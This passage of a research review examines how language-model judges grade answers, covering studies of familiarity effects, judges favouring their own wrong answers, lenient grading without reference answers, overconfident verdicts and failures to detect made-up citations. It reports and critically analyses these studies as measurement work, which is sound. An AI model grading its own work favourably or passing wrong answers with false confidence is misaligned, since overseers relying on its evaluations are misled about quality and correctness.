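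Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions of 500 answers, so small changes in wording can evidently affect a judge's verdict without affecting quality. Mahbub and Feng attribute the change in verdicts to judges being less able to recognise their own writing. Familiarity would explain it equally well, because swapping words in a text usually makes it less predictable to the model that wrote it. The experiment didn't measure perplexity, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

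They also tried the reverse, having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer in the judge's own style. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often, though the change should have helped the other answer if familiar style were the main cause. The researchers suggest that with the difference in style gone, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. This counts against an explanation based on style alone, but the judge may still have found its own conclusion easier to predict than the other model's.

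A further test paired the other model's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though it contradicted their own answer. These judges apparently sometimes preferred familiar writing to an answer that matched their own.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, but couldn't produce suitable stories. Asking a model for an improbable story had no clear effect on predictability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, raised the average surprise by 0.77 per token. However, in the four pairs they read without knowing which story was which, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the altered ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One altered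 story described a river on a map and then said it hadn't existed for centuries.

Choosing naturally less predictable stories didn't work either. Two of the four they read were incoherent, so a judge that preferred the predictable stories might have been right. They therefore never showed the pairs to a judge.

The nearest causal estimate comes from search engines. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, used a language model to rewrite documents at different temperatures, while keeping the meaning nearly the same. Versions with lower perplexity got higher relevance scores from the search models. To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers compared machine-written and human-written versions. With a single yes/no comparison like this, their method amounts to

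effect of perplexity = difference in average score / difference in average perplexity.

Across six search models and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates had the expected sign, and 10 were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak. The calculation assigns the whole difference in score to perplexity, so if the rewriting also made documents clearer or brought their vocabulary closer to the search query, those effects would be counted as effects of perplexity. Search models also score how well a document matches a query, not whether an answer is correct.

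### Preference and confidence

Most of these experiments recorded which text a judge preferred, or whether it passed a criterion:

| Study | Measure of familiarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Perplexity | Choice between two replies |
| Awuni and colleagues | Average token log-probability | Choice between two answers |
| Pombal and colleagues | Perplexity | Yes/no verdict on one criterion |
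| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | Perplexity of the answer's main words | Difference in log-probability between two choices |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Average surprise per token | Probability of choosing a story |
| Mahbub and Feng | None | Choice between two answers |

The probabilities in the table are a form of token-probability confidence, but they only measure how confident a judge is about which of two texts is better. Familiarity could also raise a judge's confidence in both answers without changing its choice, and a pairwise comparison would miss that effect.

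Judges may also be less likely to change their verdicts on familiar text. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether additional context changed the verdicts of judges that decide whether a text is safe. The judges were more likely to change their verdicts when the text contained rarer words. But a judge that keeps its verdict isn't necessarily reporting high confidence, and word frequency is only a rough measure of a judge's knowledge.

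Kim and Kang found that models were more confident in the standard wording of a right answer than in an alternative wording. This is still the most relevant evidence on stated confidence. Knowing the right answer doesn't easily explain the gap, but the models may have been more confident because the standard wording agreed with their own guess, rather than because it was easier to predict.

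## Whether judges favour their own answers, or only grade badly where they fail

When a judge gives a high score to its own wrong answer, it may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to detect the mistake. If it can't detect the mistake, it should be about as lenient when another model makes a similar one. A developer can avoid favouritism by never letting a model grade itself, but this doesn't help if the judge can't detect the mistake, because it will also misgrade other models that make it.

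### Recognising its own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) make the best-known case that judges favour their own answers. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In one test they asked it which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written. They took the probability of each choice from the model's token probabilities and averaged it over both orders of the two summaries.

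GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the trained versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, followed the same trend.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also found that training made the models' choices more confident, which could raise both measures. If a model already gives its own summaries a slightly higher probability in both tests, making its probabilities more extreme will raise both scores.

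In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2. This suggests that some judges favour text because it is labelled as their own, but the text a judge grades normally has no such label.

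Summaries also have no answer key, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own because they were better. Panickssery and colleagues point out that for any two of their models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 100%. At least one model must therefore have misjudged some pairs, but favouritism isn't the only possible cause. Suppose GPT-4's summary is better than Llama 2's in 80% of cases. If GPT-4 judges perfectly, it picks its own 80% of the time, and if Llama 2 guesses, it picks its own 50% of the time. The rates add up to 130% even though neither model favours itself. Llama 2 was close to guessing, since it reversed 89% of its preferences when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

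### When the judge's answer really is better

A model that usually gives the better answer should usually prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* tested how far this explains self-preference on tasks with checkable answers: competition maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven opponents, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge could pick either answer or call a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and if it picked a different answer each time, the researchers recorded a tie.

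They used four measures:

- **Self-preference ratio:** the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer.
- **Judge accuracy:** among pairs with exactly one right answer, the share in which the judge picks it.
- **Legitimate self-preference:** among the same pairs, the share of the judge's picks of its own answer in which that answer was right.
- **Harmful self-preference:** among pairs in which only the opponent was right, the share in which the judge picks its own answer.

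Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one right answer, and the judge wrote the right answer in 90 of them and the wrong one in the other 10. It picks its own answer in 88 of the 90 and in 6 of the 10, with no ties. Its accuracy is 92%. Its legitimate self-preference is 94%, because its own answer is right in 88 of the 94 pairs where it picks itself. Its harmful self-preference is 60%, because it picks itself in 6 of the 10 pairs where its own answer is wrong.

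The real results had the same pattern. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 on MMLU, 0.80 in maths and 0.90 in programming. When only one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own over an opponent's, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when only the opponent's answer was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

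The correlations are weaker evidence of good judging than they appear, because a judge that always picked its own answer would also become more accurate as its answers improved. Against Gemma-2-2B in maths, Qwen2.5-72B had a judge accuracy of 96.9%, yet it picked its own answer every time that answer was wrong and Gemma's was right. Always picking its own answer would have been at least as accurate.

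The 86% can also mislead, because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The figure was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The five were mostly weak models that were rarely right when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong. The published percentages suggest that the 100% against Gemma-2-2B comes from no more than two problems.

The opponent mattered on MMLU too, where Qwen2.5-72B's harmful self-preference was 21% against GPT-4o and 100% against Llama-3.2-1B. When a tiny model gets a multiple-choice question right and a large one gets it wrong, the tiny model may have guessed and given a poor explanation. If the large model is the judge and prefers its own better-argued answer, it is wrong, but it might have preferred that answer whoever wrote it.

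Harmful self-preference tended to be higher for models that answered more questions correctly, especially in maths and on MMLU. The researchers suggest that more capable models are more confident in their answers even when they are wrong. However, the questions a strong model fails are harder, and its mistakes on them are probably more convincing. Separating favouritism from the effect of more convincing mistakes requires knowing how the same judge treats other models' mistakes.

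### Measuring the bias without an answer key

For open-ended questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the answer key with a "gold judgement", a majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for those answers.

Measured against the gold win rate, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold win rate was 54.5%, for a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%, so comparing only the two judges could suggest either that Qwen favoured itself or that Llama did.

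A gold judgement made by models can be wrong. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model, it agreed with human annotators on 74. The larger model's overall win rates under the two sets of judgements were still close, at 66% and 63%, because some of the disagreements cancelled out.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But guessing can also produce a large score. A tiny model that deserves to win 10% of its comparisons but picks at random will choose its own answer 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 40 points. So the measure corrects for the quality of the answers, but it still counts a weak judge's inability to grade them as self-preference.

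### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* addresses this problem with a control. The researchers reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both studies of harmful and gold-judged self-preference, and added a comparison in which the judge had no answer of its own to favour. For tasks with an answer key, it works like this:

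1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and an opponent answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Find another model that also answered the question wrongly, and put its answer in place of the judge's. The opponent's right answer stays the same.
4. Measure the probability that the judge gives to this substitute. If several models qualify, average over them.
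5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If s(own) is the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one, and s(other) is the same for another model's wrong answer, then

excess self-preference = average of [s(own) − s(other)].

A paired t-test then checks whether the excess is reliably above zero. It divides the excess by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N, where N is the number of examples.

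On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%. This was 19.3 points higher than the average for other models' wrong answers, which was therefore 42.7%. The paper presents this as a fall from 62.0% to 19.3%, but the first number is a probability and the second is a difference between two probabilities. A judge that guessed would score 50% on the first and 0 on the second.

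About two thirds of what looked like self-preference was leniency that Qwen2.5-72B also showed to other models' mistakes. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges without a reference answer grade much worse on questions they can't answer. The remaining excess of 19.3 points is still substantial. It ranged from 9.5 to 33.6 points across all seven opponents, so it doesn't depend on one unusual comparison.

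### What the 89.6% and the 51% refer to

The paper reports that, across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control, and the rest comes from the judge's difficulty with the questions. It also reports that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant.

The conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the same figures differently. Its abstract gives 51% as a share of "examples", which supposedly cover 89.6% of total self-preference. The summary for general readers states that true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. These descriptions can't all be correct, because a bias absent in about 90% of instances can't also be significant in half of them.

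The published results support the first description. For each combination of judge and dataset, the researchers calculated a relative reduction, which for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU is

(62.0 − 19.3) / 62.0 = 68.9%.

The plain average of these reductions over the 50 combinations outside news summaries is 89.5%, so the 89.6% is almost certainly this average. (Including the four combinations for news summaries would make it about 93%.) The 89.6% is therefore the average size of a reduction, not a share of instances or examples. The 51% seems to be a share of experiments, since 28 of the 54 combinations in the paper's table, or 52%, have a significant excess.

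The reduction can average 90% while half the experiments still have a significant excess, because even a small excess can be significant with enough examples. Llama-3.1-8B's excess on translations was only 3.2 points, but it was highly significant because there were 690 examples. The average is also raised by reductions of more than 100%, which occurred when a judge was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models'.

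Averaged over the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own wrong answers a probability of about 39% and other models' wrong answers about 34%. The average favouritism is therefore about 5 points, and most of the 39% is ordinary error.

That average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +20.0 (20) | +19.3 (50) | +10.3 (45) |
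| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 (50) | +23.3 (58) | +9.0 (63) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 (71) | +2.8 (173) | −0.4 (107) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 (144) | −12.6 (210) | −0.3 (147) |

The table shows the excess in percentage points, with the number of examples in brackets. The two large judges usually favoured their own mistakes and the two small ones mostly didn't. But strong judges make few mistakes, so their figures come from small samples. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess in maths is an average over only 20 examples.

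### How sure the judges were

The researchers also tested whether judges are more certain when one of the answers is their own. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If the judge gives one answer a probability of p and the other 1 − p, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when the judge is split evenly between two verdicts, 0.47 bits when it gives one of them 90%, and 0 when it is certain. On questions the judges had answered wrongly, average entropy was about the same whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or another model's, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.85 across judges and datasets. The paper presents this as further evidence that the judges' uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the question rather than from seeing their own work.

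This is weak evidence against favouritism, because entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 90% and another model's wrong answer 10% has the same entropy in both cases. It is better evidence about confidence, which apparently depends much more on the judge and the material than on who wrote the answer.

Judges were only slightly less confident in their choice between answers when they had answered the question wrongly themselves than when they had answered it correctly. The average difference was about 0.1 bits, equivalent to a judge going from 90% sure to about 86% sure.

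### What the control misses

The control works only if the substitute's wrong answer is about as convincing as the judge's. The researchers required both answers to lose to the same opponent, but one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. They found that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but this doesn't guarantee a good match on the questions that a strong judge fails. Most of the substitutes available for the strongest judges are weaker models, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch weaker models' mistakes more easily. If so, a strong judge would seem to favour itself merely because its own mistakes were harder to spot.

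The news summaries may have the opposite problem. With the control, the excess for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was −18 to −23 points, so they seemed biased against their own summaries. But the substitutes for GPT-4 were newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. A summary by one of these could lose to the opponent's and still be clearly better than GPT-4's. The reversal therefore doesn't refute Panickssery and colleagues.

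Two further checks used closer matches. One kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. These are the averages over maths, MMLU and programming for three of the strongest judges:

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
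| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |

The check in which the judge's own response and the substitute reach the same wrong answer is more informative. A judge that believes the answer is B will tend to prefer any response that concludes B, whoever wrote it. In the main experiment, this agreement counts as self-preference if the substitute concluded C. When both responses conclude B, agreement can't explain a preference between them, yet these three judges still favoured their own by 8 to 14 points. The other eight judges didn't favour theirs.

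With the two closest models as substitutes, the excess shrank for all three judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's was more than twice its standard error. Some of strong judges' apparent favouritism may therefore come from comparing their mistakes with those of weaker models.

The labels are another weakness. Maths, MMLU and programming have answer keys or tests, but for general instructions, translations and truthfulness the researchers used the same three-model vote as Chen, Wang and colleagues. Any two of those models agreed only moderately (κ of 0.60 to 0.68). GPT-5.2 labelled the news summaries. If the labelling models underrate answers in a judge's style, the judge will seem to prefer inferior answers when it only disagrees with the labels.

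The control also subtracts some effects of familiarity. Suppose a judge gives a plausible wrong answer 30%, adds 10 points if it contains a common mistake, and adds another 10 if the wording is typical of the judge's own. Its own wrong answer, which has both features, gets 50%, and a substitute with the same mistake but different wording gets 40%. The 10-point excess comes from the wording, which can raise the score without the judge recognising the answer as its own. The effect of the common mistake cancels out, although it also made the judge overrate a wrong answer.

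Familiarity could therefore still affect a judge whose excess is zero, and a judge with a positive excess may not be recognising its own work. Models from the judge's own family might make misleading substitutes, since their text may also be familiar to the judge, but when the researchers left them out, the average excess rose by only 0.3 points. Familiar wording may not explain all of the remaining excess, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference on programming even among answers with low perplexity.

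### Whether stronger judges are more biased

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, while the experiments with substitutes tended to find more in larger models. The disagreement probably comes partly from how the studies score weak judges. A small model that guesses gets a high DBG score whenever its own answers are poor, but in the experiments with substitutes, guessing produces no excess over the control.

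A third method also finds that being more capable doesn't protect a judge from the bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models on 100 questions. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They then measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include the judge's answers.

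To exclude judges that were guessing, Yang and colleagues kept only models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Among these, more capable models were often no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. Having judges compare answers separately on several dimensions reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

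The paired answers may not have been as equal in quality as intended. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. On a deliberately difficult set of answers that human annotators had sorted by quality, the model scores matched the annotators' judgements of whether two answers were equally good about 80% of the time. If a strong model's answers were slightly better than the scores showed, some of its preference for them would be justified.

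### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

In most of these experiments the judge gave its verdict immediately, as a single letter. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also tested five judges that reasoned step by step first, and harmful self-preference fell for all five on all three tasks. It fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B in maths, and from 73% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

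Models trained to produce long reasoning had even lower rates. On programming, a version of Llama-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a rate of 9%, compared with 35% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 44% for no reasoning. This comparison is less clean because the retrained model judged its own new answers, which contained different mistakes.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* disputes that reasoning reliably reduces self-preference. With the control, the researchers describe the benefit as inconsistent, with increases for Qwen models and on MMLU. Their published figures for the excess are more favourable to reasoning than that description suggests:

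| Judge | MATH500, no reasoning | MATH500, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | +0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | +4.4 | +23.3 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +18.9 | +10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | +18.4 | +12.9 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 | +8.3 | +17.1 | +10.3 |

On MMLU, the excess fell for all five judges. The uncorrected probability that a judge gave to its own wrong answers rose for four of them, but the paper itself argues that this probability is a poor measure of self-preference. In programming, the excess fell for four of the five judges. It rose for most judges only in maths.

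The sample sizes also differ greatly between the two conditions. Qwen2.5-14B had 28 maths examples without reasoning and 122 with it, so much of its apparent jump from −2.8 to +18.4 could be due to chance in the smaller sample.

The two studies also used different measures. Harmful self-preference falls whenever a judge gets better at spotting its own mistakes, even if it gets equally better at spotting everyone else's, whereas the excess falls only if the gap between those two abilities narrows. Reasoning could therefore make a judge more accurate on questions it had failed without making it more impartial. The earlier study also didn't count ties as harmful, unlike the later one, so a judge that became less decisive after reasoning would seem less biased.

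Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, two of them trained to reason at length. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, while the reasoning models scored 4.8 and 0.6. The models and their answers differ, so the comparison can't show how reasoning affects a given judge, but it does show that training a model to reason doesn't by itself remove the bias.

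## Judging by plausibility when the judge has no answer to check against

Judges approve many wrong answers that they didn't write, so favouritism toward their own answers can't fully explain their leniency. Another explanation is that a judge that hasn't been given the correct answer, and hasn't worked it out itself, scores the candidate answer on how plausible it looks. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on why the judge doesn't have the correct answer.

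### Why there may be no answer to check against

The question may have an answer that other models or people can find but this judge can't. It may be a problem that nobody has solved. Or it may have no correct answer, because it has a false premise or leaves out necessary information. For example, nobody can work out how long a train travelling at 80 km/h takes to reach the coast if the question doesn't give the distance.

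*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates questions that are too hard for a model from questions with no determinate answer. To create the hard questions, the researchers rewrote ordinary maths problems so that each still had a single correct answer but was extremely difficult to solve without a calculator or code.

A well-behaved judge would treat these cases differently:

| Question | Confidence in a candidate that gives a definite answer |
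|---|---|
| Solvable, but not by this judge | The share of similar-looking answers that are right, lowered if the judge finds an error |
| Unsolved by anyone | Very low at first, and high only if every step survives checking |
| No correct answer | Close to 0 |

On a question with no correct answer, the judge should be close to 100% confident in a reply that points out the flaw. If the judge only suspects a flaw, let u be the probability that the question is flawed, and r the probability that the candidate is right if it isn't. The confidence should then be

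(1 − u) × r.

With u = 0.4 and r = 0.5, that is 30%. A reply that says the question has no answer should get at most 40%.

### The argument that only plausibility is left

The argument that a judge without a reference can score only plausibility has three premises:

1. The judge sees the question and the candidate, but no correct answer.
2. It can't work out the correct answer itself.
3. Without a correct answer, it can assess only how the candidate looks.

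*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* makes a precise version of this argument using a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let C be whether the candidate is correct, T the text the judge reads, and S a score computed from that text alone. Then

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; T),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However capable the judge is, its score can't reveal more about correctness than the text does.

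In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The reply looked careful, and its wording gave no sign of an error. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

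A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. One benchmark tested whether three judges could tell if claims agree with their sources. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but their balanced accuracy ranged only from 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and from 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

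The argument is much weaker for mathematics. The text of a well-posed maths problem contains all the information needed to determine its answer, so the inequality sets no useful limit. The judge's difficulty is working out what follows from that text.

Premise 3 is also false whenever the judge can check part of an answer without solving the problem. Someone who can't factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are its factors. A judge that couldn't write a proof may still detect a contradiction between two lines of one. Even for factual questions, the judge's general knowledge may rule out some answers, although the paper describes that knowledge as partial and unreliable.

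### Checking a solution without solving the problem

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research-level mathematics. Each problem had nine model-written solutions, four right and five wrong. Four open models rated the solutions from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, and their AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.71. The judges couldn't have raised these figures by recognising easy problems, because every problem had the same mix of right and wrong solutions.

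These judges did better than guessing, but that could be because right solutions look better than wrong ones. Wrong solutions could still be quite convincing. One correctly reduced its problem to counting a certain type of mathematical object, but then counted a different type and answered 170 instead of 11,504.

Relying on appearance could also make a judge worse than guessing. Two reward models (models trained to score answers) had AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.21 on the same task. They usually scored wrong solutions above right ones, though we can't tell from these figures which features of the solutions caused this.

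Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, provide stronger evidence that judges can do more than assess appearance. Their method, OSVerify, changes what the judge has to do while leaving its knowledge the same:

1. A model splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each.
2. A model checks each proposed error separately, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
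3. Repeating this check gives a probability that each error is serious. The highest of these probabilities becomes the score for rejecting the solution.

The researchers used fairly weak models so that the problems would often be too hard for them, and withheld the reference solutions. They then measured how many wrong solutions each method could reject while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the right ones. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

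| Method | Putnam100 (competition problems) | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Share of repeated verdicts that reject it | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that a result of 0% means a method could have met the 5% limit only by accepting every solution. The test sets were small. FirstProof-Eval had only 35 correct solutions, so a method could wrongly reject at most one and stay within the limit.

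Since OSVerify used the same model, many of the wrong solutions must have contained errors that the model could recognise but had missed when it judged the whole solution. Repeating the overall verdict gave only limited improvement. A judge's low score with an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show that it can't check solutions more accurately.

Son and colleagues scored a solution by putting it in a model's prompt as a worked example and measuring how often the model then solved closely related problems with known answers. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80 for gpt-oss-120b. The method still needs reference answers, but for the related problems rather than the one being judged.

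### Confident judgements of prose

The plausibility argument is strongest when the answer depends on a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the judge's knowledge, such as an obscure date, the contents of an unseen document, or whether a cited paper exists. Prose answers often make many claims about such facts, with no steps for the judge to check.

Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up claims. Human labelers had marked half of the responses as containing made-up claims, and the judges had no reference to check them against.

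| Judge | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96% |

JEV's confidence did not help identify its wrong verdicts. Its AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.498, where 0.5 is chance. Its Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The judges were about 69% to 70% accurate on summaries shown with their source documents, but those texts and labels were different, so the source documents may not explain all of the improvement.

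The labels may also have made the judges look worse than they were. When people rechecked some of HaluEval's short answers, 24 of 26 apparent errors shared by JEV and GPT-6 came from labels that the evidence didn't support. If the labels for prose are similarly unreliable, even an excellent judge would score closer to 50%. Li and colleagues also didn't test GPT-6 on the prose responses. The results are good evidence that these three judges were overconfident, but how overconfident they were is uncertain.

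Other studies have found the same leniency without measuring confidence. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally matched human judgements in the subset that people checked.

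*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale. It attributes this to most responses seeming strong when a judge sees them on their own. Most of them may have been good, but bunched ratings still make it hard to tell which ones weren't.

### Leniency when the answer is available

A missing reference can't be the only cause of leniency, because judges can be too generous even when they have one. In *RealMath-Eval*, four judges graded 224 high-school students' exam solutions using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The judges' marks were off by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the solutions. When a second person regraded 50 of the solutions, none of the second marks differed from the first by that much.

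The researchers examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in the remaining 18 it misgraded solutions because of skipped steps or unusual formatting. The researchers say the judge favours work that is "roughly correct". Current models can solve nearly all high-school maths problems, so a missing answer or a lack of ability is unlikely to explain these errors.

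Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, also gave their judges the correct answers. They tested 16 small models, and the three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. This can reflect a strong bias toward acceptance if most of the answers are right. Suppose 80% are right, a judge makes errors on 10% of all answers, and 60% of those errors are false acceptances. The judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers but rejects only 5% of the right ones.

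A judge that is given a reference answer may also fail to follow it when it conflicts with the answer it would have given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and adjusted the candidate answers to match. Many judges then graded much less reliably, although they only had to compare the candidate with the reference.

### Questions nobody has solved

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted judge models to filter out bad answers before experts reviewed the rest. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers first tested the judges on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers.

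The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 13% of those answers were right, and that the judges accepted these shares:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 87% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% |
| o3, repeated checks in three stages | 34% | 11% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using those checks | 25% | 6% |

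With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. o3 did much better, so a judge can do better than guessing on questions it usually can't answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues report that o3 answered 20% of these questions correctly and correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than answering, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because a judge that rejected every answer in the main test would have been correct 87% of the time.

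Even the strictest judges in the table were right about only 40% of the answers they accepted. This is partly because right answers were rare. If a share p of all candidates are right, and a judge accepts a share a of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)w).

On the research problems in FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify accepted at least 95% of correct solutions and 42% of incorrect ones. If one candidate in 20 were correct, about 11% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. A well-calibrated judge should therefore have low confidence in most answers it accepts for unsolved questions, unless it can check them very thoroughly.

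The results on the unsolved questions were about as poor. Of the model answers that passed the three-stage checks with o3, people were able to check 91 and found that 10 were right. The answers often cited references that didn't exist, which the judge failed to detect. A made-up citation makes an answer look better researched, and a judge that can't look it up may have no way to tell it's fake.

Most of this research recorded only whether the judge accepted an answer, but Nie, Liu and colleagues used a judge's stated confidence to help choose their questions. GPT-4o tried to answer about 34,000 unanswered questions, and o4-mini estimated the probability that each answer was correct, averaging 51%. Nobody checked all those answers, so the share that were correct is unknown, but an average that high is surprising for popular questions that had gone unanswered for years. After the researchers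 removed questions with high estimates and those that failed other checks, the average for the remaining questions was 14%.

These were 2025 models, and judges can now help solve open problems. Nie, Ye and colleagues used OSVerify to check the work of an automated problem solver, and the two systems helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of mathematics. Human experts then confirmed the proofs.

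### Questions with no correct answer

If a question has no correct answer, a judge has to detect the question's flaw before it can grade a candidate answer properly. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested whether models represent such flaws internally without mentioning them. They gave seven models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction.

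Two linear probes were trained on each model's activations as it worked. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87. The "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's written response would treat the problem as solvable, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes relied on partly different patterns of activity.

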